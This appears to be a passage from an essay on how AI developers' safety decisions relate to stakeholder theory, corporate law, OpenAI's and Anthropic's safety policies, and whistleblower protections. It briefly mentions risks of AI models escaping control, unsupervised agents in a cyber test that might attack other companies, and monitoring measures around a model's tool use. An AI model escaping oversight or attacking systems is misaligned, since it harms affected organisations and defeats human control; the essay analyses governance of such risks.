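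Phillips called the people with this special claim "normative" stakeholders. Others are "derivative" stakeholders, who matter to managers only because they can help or harm the company and its normative stakeholders. Competitors, protest groups and journalists are usually derivative. A manager should pay attention to a newspaper that is investigating the company, but does not owe it a share of the benefits or a part in decisions. This distinction resolves a difficulty with Freeman's broad definition, which counts both a hostile spy agency and a loyal employee as stakeholders.

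The theory's drawback is that a firm owes least to people who have contributed nothing to it and cannot affect it. The hospital has not helped build the AI model, so it is not a normative stakeholder in the developer, even though a bad decision may harm the hospital more than it harms any employee. If the hospital also cannot affect the developer, it is not even a derivative stakeholder.

Phillips answers that companies have ordinary moral duties to everyone. A company must not kill, defraud or recklessly endanger anyone, whether or not that person is a stakeholder. Fairness to stakeholders is an additional duty, just as parents have duties to their own child beyond those everyone has towards children. This reply is sound but incomplete. It means that nobody can excuse a dangerous release by saying that the victims had no stake in the company, but it moves the most serious safety duties out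 of stakeholder theory and into general ethics. An advocate for the hospital would then have to show that the ordinary duty not to endanger people includes a duty to consult them, and the fairness principle doesn't help to show this.

The argument could apply to more people if "contribution" covered more than money and labour, since AI developers train their models on text that millions of people wrote. Those writers did not choose to join a cooperative scheme, but the principle depends mainly on whether the developer chose to accept the benefit. Even so, the developer would owe them for their writing, so it would owe no more to a writer who faces greater risk, such as one who lives beside a vulnerable power station.

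### Goodpaster's paradox

In 1991 the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster described a problem for any theory that extends managers' duties beyond shareholders. If managers consider other stakeholders only as a way to increase profits, they are being strategic, which is not especially moral. If they instead serve every group with the loyalty they owe to shareholders, they betray the shareholders, who invested on the understanding that they would have a special claim. It therefore seems both ethically required and ethically wrong for managers to serve other stakeholders as they serve shareholders.

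Goodpaster's solution was to distinguish two kinds of duty. Managers owe shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a special loyalty to people who have entrusted their interests to them. They owe everyone else the duties that any decent person has, such as not to injure or deceive. These ordinary duties limit what managers may do for shareholders, because shareholders who lack a moral permission cannot give it to managers. If it would be wrong for shareholders to endanger a city, it is also wrong for a chief executive to do it on their behalf. Similarly, a lawyer works for her client and not for the other side, but she may not forge evidence even if her client wants her to.

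Freeman replied in 1994 that the paradox arises only if we assume that business decisions and ethical decisions are separate. He rejected this assumption, which he called the separation thesis, because a decision to put shareholders first is itself a moral decision about whose interests count and needs a defence like any other. He has a point, since Goodpaster assumed that shareholders' trust creates a special claim while the trust of an employee who moves across the country for a job does not. But rejecting the separation thesis doesn't remove the practical conflict. A manager who owes equal loyalty to investors who want a release and to employees who oppose it must still disappoint one group.

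Goodpaster's solution gives outsiders a good deal of protection in safety decisions but little influence over them. A developer would have to respect the hospital's right not to suffer reckless harm, whatever the shareholders wanted, but it could decide what counts as reckless without asking the hospital.

### Jensen's objection

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager told to pursue several goals at once has no goal. Suppose a developer could delay a release by two months. The delay would cost investors $500 million, give the security team time for more tests, leave business customers without a product they had planned around, and slightly reduce the danger to the public. A manager who must serve all four groups can justify either choice, and nobody can show afterwards that the manager chose badly, because no rule states how much investors should give up for a given reduction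 in danger.

Bebchuk and Tallarita similarly find that supporters of stakeholder governance tend to overlook how often stakeholder groups' interests conflict, generally offer no method for balancing them, and leave the matter to managers' discretion. Jensen proposed a single goal instead, the company's total long-run market value. He agreed that managers cannot achieve it if they mistreat important stakeholders, which brings his view close to the instrumental case.

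Jensen's goal does provide a rule of exchange, but it gives the wrong answer in the invented example, where going ahead raises the company's expected value by $1 billion. He recognised this limitation, claiming that maximising companies' value serves society only where there is no monopoly and no externality (a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction). A disaster whose victims cannot recover their losses is an extreme externality. Like Friedman, Jensen left governments to correct externalities.

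Freeman and his colleagues have replied that managers already balance several goals. Even a manager who cares only about shareholders has to weigh this year's profits against those of the next decade, and has no formula for how much to spend on research. They also argue that managers should look for a way to serve several groups at once before they accept a trade-off. A developer could, for instance, release the model to a few vetted customers while testing continues. This advice is sensible and reduces the number of hard choices, but some will remain.

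Another reply, which fits safety policies better, is that a duty can be a limit instead of one more goal. A builder has to meet the fire code and may then maximize profit, without having to weigh fire deaths against dollars on each project. The thresholds in AI developers' safety policies work the same way, because they set conditions a model has to meet before the company may pursue revenue from it. A precise limit gives managers a definite instruction. But when OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, someone still has to decide how much is sufficient, which brings back Jensen's problem of weighing one goal against another. The problem also returns whenever the company rewrites the limit.

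### The evidence on stakeholder pledges

Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that harm to stakeholders, meaning groups other than shareholders, is a serious problem, but they argue that corporate leaders will not solve it voluntarily. Their evidence comes partly from a pledge made in August 2019 by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. The pledge replaced an earlier commitment to shareholders with a promise to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The companies whose leaders signed were worth more than $11 trillion, over a third of the American stock market.

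Bebchuk and Tallarita asked these companies who had approved the decision to sign the pledge. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that the board had not approved it. Boards normally vote on major changes, so the researchers infer that the chief executives did not expect the pledge to change much. The researchers also read the corporate governance guidelines of all the public companies that had joined. Many had revised their guidelines in the year after the pledge, but most of the guidelines still put shareholders first.

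In the 1980s and 1990s most American states passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, suppliers and communities when deciding whether to sell the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examined the terms of more than a hundred acquisitions under these statutes. Corporate leaders had bargained for higher returns for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but had generally obtained nothing for employees, suppliers, communities or the environment. Bebchuk and colleagues considered several explanations and concluded that the most plausible was that leaders have incentives not to protect stakeholders beyond what serves shareholders. Only shareholders vote for directors, and leaders' pay and careers depend mainly on keeping shareholders satisfied.

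Bebchuk and Tallarita think that pledges can also do harm by making leaders less accountable, since a chief executive with poor results can claim to have been serving someone other than the shareholders. Pledges may also lead the public and lawmakers to believe that regulation is unnecessary. Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather have laws that protect workers and consumers, and taxes on carbon. Colin Mayer, an Oxford finance scholar who supports broader corporate purposes, replied that they had asked which arrangement is most profitable when they should have asked which is best for society. They answered that they had also asked what is best for society, but had reached a different conclusion about what works.

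Supporters of stakeholder theory have stronger replies than Mayer's. A chief executive who believed the company already served its stakeholders would have seen no need for a board vote, and the 48 companies that answered may not be typical. The sale of a company is also an unusual moment, because the directors often leave soon afterwards and no longer need the employees' goodwill. And if leaders regularly neglect a duty, the fault may lie in how companies choose and reward them.

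This evidence counts less against Evan and Freeman's proposal than against a pledge, because they wanted to change who sits on the board. Bebchuk and his co-authors studied leaders whom only shareholders could replace, so their results do not show what directors elected by other groups would do. Bebchuk and Tallarita did consider new rules for electing directors and setting executives' pay, and judged that giving leaders good incentives to serve every group would be difficult and very costly. They also doubted that writing a public purpose into a company's founding documents achieves much by itself.

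In a later article, Tallarita argues that the long dispute over corporate purpose is really about managers' privileges, which in law means what they may do without breaching a duty to anyone. A chief executive who is allowed to consider the public may delay a dangerous release or go ahead with it, but that permission gives the public no power to challenge either decision.

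## The difference between being consulted and having standing

A company that says it involved stakeholders in a decision may have sent them a document, asked for their opinion or given them a vote. People call all of these participation, but only the vote limits what the company can do. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the United States government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, distinguished the different meanings of the word in her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*.

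### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein arranged participation on eight rungs according to how much power people have over the result. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as real participation, because officials use them to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. Above these are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because people may hear and be heard but cannot make sure that anyone acts on their views. In placation, for example, officials might put a few chosen residents on a committee where the other members can outvote them. The top three rungs are partnership, where residents share decisions with officials; delegated power, where they have the main say over a particular plan; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

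Sherry Arnstein's central claim was that participation without a transfer of power lets officials say they considered everyone while only some people benefit. On her scale, OpenAI's option of asking independent experts for an opinion is consultation, however good the experts are.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single group and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum, writing about health services in 2006, objected that the ladder measures only power and leaves out what else people may want from taking part. Patients who help redesign a clinic may care more about improving it than about controlling it. The political scientist Archon Fung argued in the same year that the ladder mixes a description of how much power people have with the assumption that more is better. He thought consultation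 was sometimes more suitable than control.

Some safety policy decisions support Fung's point. For example, a public vote on whether a test for biological weapons knowledge is hard enough would require the company to publish the test, which could be dangerous. But his point doesn't show that consultation is enough for decisions such as how much risk to accept, where experts have less of an advantage.

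The ladder also leaves a gap between consultation and partnership. A court can make a company reconsider a decision without helping to run it, and a rule can require the company to explain its decision without giving anyone else a vote. These intermediate powers may matter more than the top rungs for an AI developer, whose managers are unlikely to hand control to outsiders.

### Five kinds of participation

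Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and an association of hospitals fears that criminals will use it. The association could have any of the following:

- It is informed if the developer tells it about the release.
- It is consulted if the developer asks for its views but stays free to disregard them.
- It is owed an answer if the developer must explain which of its objections it accepted and why it rejected the others.
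- It can challenge the decision if it can take its case to a court, a regulator or an independent panel with the power to make the developer reconsider.
- It can stop the decision if the release cannot go ahead without its agreement, which is a veto.

Standing means a recognised right to be heard, to receive an answer or to challenge a decision, and the developer cannot withdraw that right at will. Lawyers use the word more narrowly for the right to bring a case to court. An association with standing may lose every argument, but the developer cannot ignore it.

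The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Courts can set aside a regulation if the agency fails to respond to significant comments. Commenters have no veto, and agencies often reject their requests, but an agency cannot skip the procedure except in certain cases, such as emergencies.

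The five kinds of participation are separate powers, and having one does not guarantee the others. Some shareholders can challenge a decision in court although nobody consulted them. A committee may have a veto today that the company can abolish tomorrow. Five questions help to show what a particular arrangement gives a party:

1. **When does the party enter?** Before a company writes a draft, outsiders can influence which dangers it covers. Once the draft exists, they can usually change only details, and after the decision they can only criticise it.
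2. **What may it see?** A hospital association that knows a model passed its tests, but not what the tests were, cannot judge whether the result is reassuring.
3. **Must the firm answer?** A duty to give reasons makes it harder to ignore a good objection and leaves a record that others can check.
4. **Does the result bind?** The party's view may settle the decision, force a second look or have no formal effect.
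5. **Can the firm end the arrangement alone?** A promise in a company's own policy lasts as long as the company wants it to. A contract usually needs the other side's consent to change, and a statute needs a legislature.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A veto is of little use to a party that learns about a decision too late or cannot see the evidence. The questions also don't cover whether the right people are taking part. A developer could give a panel early access, full information and a veto, and still choose only panellists who already agree with it.

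### What Delaware law gives affected people

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company can choose to be a public benefit corporation instead of an ordinary one. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The hospital association's members could well be "materially affected", so the directors of a developer with this form would have to consider their interests.

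The same section provides that directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Section 367, as amended in 2020, limits who may sue over how directors balance these interests. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A hospital without shares therefore cannot sue over the directors' failure to weigh its interests. It could still sue for its losses in negligence if a model harmed it, but that remedy usually comes after the damage.

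OpenAI valued its nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, so the 2% stake required to sue was worth about $10 billion. A stock market listing would cut the required stake to $2 million, which a hospital group or campaign could conceivably buy. It could then sue as a shareholder, but a neighbouring hospital that faced the same danger and owned no shares could not.

Even a qualifying shareholder would find the case hard to win. Section 365 treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who had read the test results and had no conflict of interest could meet this standard and still release a model that most careful people would hold back.

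Section 366 requires the company to report at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of affected people, but it doesn't have to send the report to anyone except shareholders. The directors and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also normally turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one. Before the 2020 amendments, this required two-thirds of the voting shares.

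Supporters of the form can reply that it is meant to protect directors who put safety before profit from shareholders who disagree, not to let outsiders sue. An open right to sue might overwhelm a company with lawsuits from everyone its products affect. The protection is valuable, but it depends on directors wanting to put safety first.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main company has been one since its restructuring in October 2025. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are ordinary corporations. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

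### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit used to control a limited liability company that ran the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object to replacing that company with a public benefit corporation. They used this position to obtain terms that Delaware's statute does not require. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware.

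The concession most relevant to safety policy is that OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than the balance in section 365, although "all of humanity" is so broad that directors could probably defend either a release or a delay as serving the mission.

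Other terms concern who can overrule the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. The corporation must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs and publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

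The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally asked to delay a model's release. He said its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company. He did not say publicly which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is.

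Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. As of September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director it had to appoint within a year of the restructuring. The group found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the members about the security failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. These gaps weaken the committee's formally strong veto because it can stop only the decisions it hears about.

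The terms also leave the public's position unclear. The attorneys general made them on the public's behalf, but members of the public are not parties to them. A person who thinks OpenAI has ignored its mission can write to an attorney general, who may or may not act. Not For Private Gain likewise urges the attorneys general to take note of what OpenAI discloses. The group also wants OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the committee's rights and to confirm that those rights would survive a stock market listing. Without the contract, outsiders cannot be sure whether OpenAI could end the arrangement on its own.

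### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policies committed it not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause. Anthropic dropped this general pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reasoning that pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead.

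Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong protections. It would then delay until its own protections matched theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

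The version in force before February already let the board make the final decision on changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky led the new version's development. The table applies the five questions to the Trust, which Anthropic had to consult, and to the general public.

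| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | General public |
|---|---|---|
| When did it enter? | Before the board's approval, on a date Anthropic has not given | On publication, which the policy allows as late as the day a change takes effect |
| What could it see? | Not stated for policy changes | The final text, a change log and Anthropic's explanation |
| Did Anthropic have to answer? | The policy sets no such duty | No |
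| Did its view bind? | No, the board decides | No |
| Could Anthropic end the arrangement alone? | Yes, by amending the policy's consultation rule in the same way | Yes, for the promise to publish changes |

Only the board had a formal power to refuse, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also have declined to propose the change. The Trust's position was stronger than the table shows, because it elects part of the board. The policy and its change log do not record what the Trust advised, whether any trustee or director objected, or whether anyone outside Anthropic commented on a draft. Employees had a protected channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but it would not have helped them contest this decision, because changing a policy by the proper procedure is not a breach.

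Readers did have some influence afterwards. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that they pointed out two unclear passages. In April it issued version 3.1, which defined the threshold for automated research more clearly and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic was not obliged to respond to these readers, and it did not restore the general pledge when it clarified the text.

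Williams and Freund doubt that the old pledge was as firm as many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding. They disliked the change at first, but concluded that a company should be honest about its constraints and drop commitments it would break in practice.

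That argument may justify the new content, but not the way Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic could have published a draft, invited objections and answered them before the board voted, and still reached the same result. People who had relied on the pledge, perhaps by taking a job at the company or opposing regulation, would at least have had a chance to argue for keeping it. Williams and Freund instead suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This would add an internal check but give outsiders no standing.

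### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's change began on 7 August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security and monitoring, and the need for an approach that went beyond the existing Preparedness Framework.

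News reports, including one in The Free Press Journal, described OpenAI as rewriting the framework, but OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the document. The difference matters to anyone hoping to comment, because "rewriting" suggests that a draft exists, while "will evolve" may mean that nobody has started one.

The public learned of the plan through OpenAI's posts and interviews. OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but did not name them or say whether they would see a draft. It had also promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra. Testers may discover that a model is dangerous, and their findings may influence the new rules, but testing does not give them a say in the wording of those rules. OpenAI has not committed to responding to outsiders' comments, and it can change its mind about involving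 them, because it stated only an intention to do so.

OpenAI's leadership would decide on changes to the framework, and the board could reverse that decision. It is less clear whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could refuse them. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has a right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. The committee has a veto over changes to the framework if that right covers them. If the right covers only particular models, the company could lower a threshold without the committee's approval, and the committee could object only to individual releases.

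It is also uncertain who inside the company would do the drafting. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The timing was also disputed. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text was still in place on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should already have had standards to apply. OpenAI could answer that it had paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter controls, and had published many of those controls in August.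 They included stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff were expected to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends partly on whether it could "specify" safeguards in a series of posts or had to put them in the framework. Any employee can raise a concern about a violation, but a hospital association that thought OpenAI had broken its commitment would have no panel to ask for a ruling.

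California's Senate Bill 53 gives the public somewhat more, but only for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document OpenAI uses to comply with the law. When a large developer materially changes the framework it publishes under the law, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public is therefore owed information and reasons, but only the state's attorney general can go to court to seek a penalty if the developer does not follow its framework. Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework trigger these duties only if they also alter the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

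Not For Private Gain criticizes the legally enforceable text for being weaker on outside involvement than the Preparedness Framework. The enforceable text provides that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", whereas the Framework commits the company to working with third parties on tests. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because under both, OpenAI decides whether outsiders take part.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 18 November 2026, three months after announcing the change. On that date OpenAI described practices it had already adopted, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use). It had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. These changes may well reduce the danger more than a revised document would, but outsiders learned of them only after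 OpenAI had made them.

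## Employees

Employees count as stakeholders in an AI developer under the broad definition and all the narrow ones. On Robert Phillips's fairness account, a developer that accepts their work owes them fair treatment. Fair treatment plausibly includes honest information about what they are building and protection from punishment for raising concerns in good faith. Evan and Freeman would have given employees a seat on the board.

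These duties protect employees' own interests. If an engineer joins a developer to improve a writing assistant and her manager moves her to a weapons project, she has a complaint about her job even if the public supports the project. Campaigners for whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger at their workplace) go further, claiming that employees can also speak for people outside the company whom its models might harm.

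### Whether employees can speak for the public

The argument runs as follows:

1. Employees know about risks that outsiders cannot see.
2. They are able to say what they know.
3. Their interests are close enough to the public's that they will object when the public would.
4. Therefore employees can speak for the public in safety decisions.

The claim about knowledge has the most support. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that employees are often the first, and possibly the only, people who could spot a dangerous development. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave a similar reason for protecting employees in its analysis of a whistleblower bill, noting that AI models are complex and opaque and that regulators have little oversight of how companies build them.

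But employees do not all know the same things. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that some of the company's leaders did not know were significant. Employees also know more about what a model can do than about how a hospital would cope with an attack.

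Confidentiality limits what employees can say. OpenAI (2026) prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help someone use it. But secrecy also means that outsiders often hear a warning without the evidence for it. When current and former OpenAI employees criticised the company in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that their charges felt thin and suggested that agreements they had signed prevented them from saying more.

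The premise about interests is the weakest, because developers pay many employees partly in shares. In the invented example of a developer worth $1 trillion, a release earned the company $2 billion but carried a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. An employee with $5 million in shares would gain about $10,000 from the release and face an expected loss of $5,000. The shares would give that employee a reason to favour the release, although society would lose from it on average. The employee would also face the disaster as a member of the public, but the rest of the public would face it without any gain from shares.

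Employees are also not a random sample of the public. People who think that nobody should build such models rarely apply to build them, and those who come to think so tend to leave. But some researchers join a developer because they worry about catastrophic risk more than most people do. In either case, the public did not choose these employees and cannot replace them.

These objections count more against employees' approval than against their warnings. Employees usually have a financial reason to believe a profitable model is safe and to stay quiet if they doubt it. A public warning from an employee therefore deserves attention, while an assurance that the model is safe may be right but is weaker evidence. Employees can give the public valuable information, but they do not represent the public, and a developer cannot treat their silence as public consent.

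In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). A credible threat to leave can make managers listen. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty leads some of them to stay and argue.

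### Reporting a concern inside the company

Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its safety policy. The July 2026 version of the safety policy sets out the procedure:

1. An employee reports a possible breach, anonymously or by name. The employee can choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.
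2. Anthropic investigates promptly and keeps a record of the report and its findings. If the investigation supports the report, the company takes action in proportion to the problem.
3. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that the investigation did not support.
4. If an investigation supports a report that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promptly tells the board. It may also tell the public, but it does not have to.

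The choice of recipient matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also helps approve models and interprets the rules in doubtful cases. An employee who thinks Anthropic wrongly approved a model might otherwise have to report the decision to someone who helped make it.

Anthropic has changed the procedure since first publishing it in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, described the original in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a revised version, which it posted publicly on 24 March. Anthropic says this version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

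By July the safety policy also required that any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. This is an improvement, but Anthropic's chief executive and president both sit on its board, so the wording alone does not guarantee that anyone outside management receives the report. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

Anthropic employees who see an unredacted Risk Report can help trigger an outside review by objecting that the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic must obtain the review if the report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust agrees with the objection.

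OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), is broader than Anthropic's breach procedure. It lets employees, contractors and others who work for the company report any good-faith concern that its technology might harm customers, third parties or society. An employee could therefore report that a safeguard was too weak even if it met the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's breach procedure would not cover the same complaint if the company had followed its safety policy, although staff could raise it in other ways.

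OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. It treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A team then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. A safety concern without intentional wrongdoing goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with subject-matter experts. OpenAI says this review "is not considered a formal investigation".

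The review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can take a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. It can also close the matter by finding that a business decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement", a phrase the policy doesn't define. The employee learns when the review has ended but has no right to have the decision itself reconsidered.

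AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations on the previous version, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI also found that the policy had no appeal procedure and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagreed with the outcome. It could not tell whether employees could enforce the policy's promise against retaliation beyond what the law already required. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

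Retaliation against whistleblowers shows why an employee might want legal protection before trusting a company's promise. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, showing that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who first reported internally. The 95% figure doesn't measure how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation, because most whistleblowers go to their employer first, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021, and an employer can retaliate only against people it knows about.

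### Legal protection

California's Senate Bill 53 gives certain employees of AI developers some protections that their employer cannot withdraw. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a danger, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. According to the text on FindLaw, the law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate the problem. It does not protect an employee who gives the same information to a journalist or to a hospital that might be at risk.

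The law gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or loss caused by the theft of a model's weights, and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the rights differ by role:

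| Person | Reports the law protects |
|---|---|
| Covered employee | Catastrophic dangers, even if the company has broken no law, and violations of the law |
| Other employee | Violations of the law, including SB 53 |
| Contractor | None, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee |

Nobody yet knows how many people are covered employees. LawAI thinks the definition could include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk, or a large share of a developer's staff, since anyone in information security helps to protect the weights. Early drafts also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The definition now excludes them, which matters because developers often hire contractors to test whether models are dangerous.

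A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the attorney general in early July 2026 that agents in a cyber test might escape and attack other companies. An attack by unsupervised agents is the type of risk the law covers, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the attack could reach one of those totals. Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face. The employee would have had a stronger case with evidence that OpenAI was violating the framework it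 publishes under the law, because any employee can report a violation.

This link to the published framework is one of the law's main strengths. A developer chooses what to promise, but once it publishes a promise, the law protects employees who report that the developer has broken it. Employees cannot use the law to argue that the developer should have promised more.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. That exception partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy on reports about the chief executive. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January policy did not mention the monthly or quarterly duties, although the company may fulfill them anyway.

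Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that cases like this silence the colleagues who remain, because almost nobody can prove retaliation. Koch leads AIWI, so he writes as an advocate, but the difficulty of proving retaliation doesn't depend on who was right in this case.

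SB 53 makes it easier for a dismissed employee to prove retaliation. The employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this rule helps only if the law protects the report, and a concern about children using an adult product would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

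Retaliating against an employee may have small consequences for a developer. LawAI reports that the state can fine the developer up to $10,000 for each act, which is insignificant for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The employee can also sue, and LawAI expects a successful plaintiff to receive damages. However, Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts further litigation over what courts can award.

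The law also leaves much of the reporting to individuals. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that a developer does not have to report the specifics of a risk, or act on it, before harm has occurred. An employee who sees a danger must therefore decide whether it is large enough to qualify and whether to risk their career on that judgment. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

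Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security flaws, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

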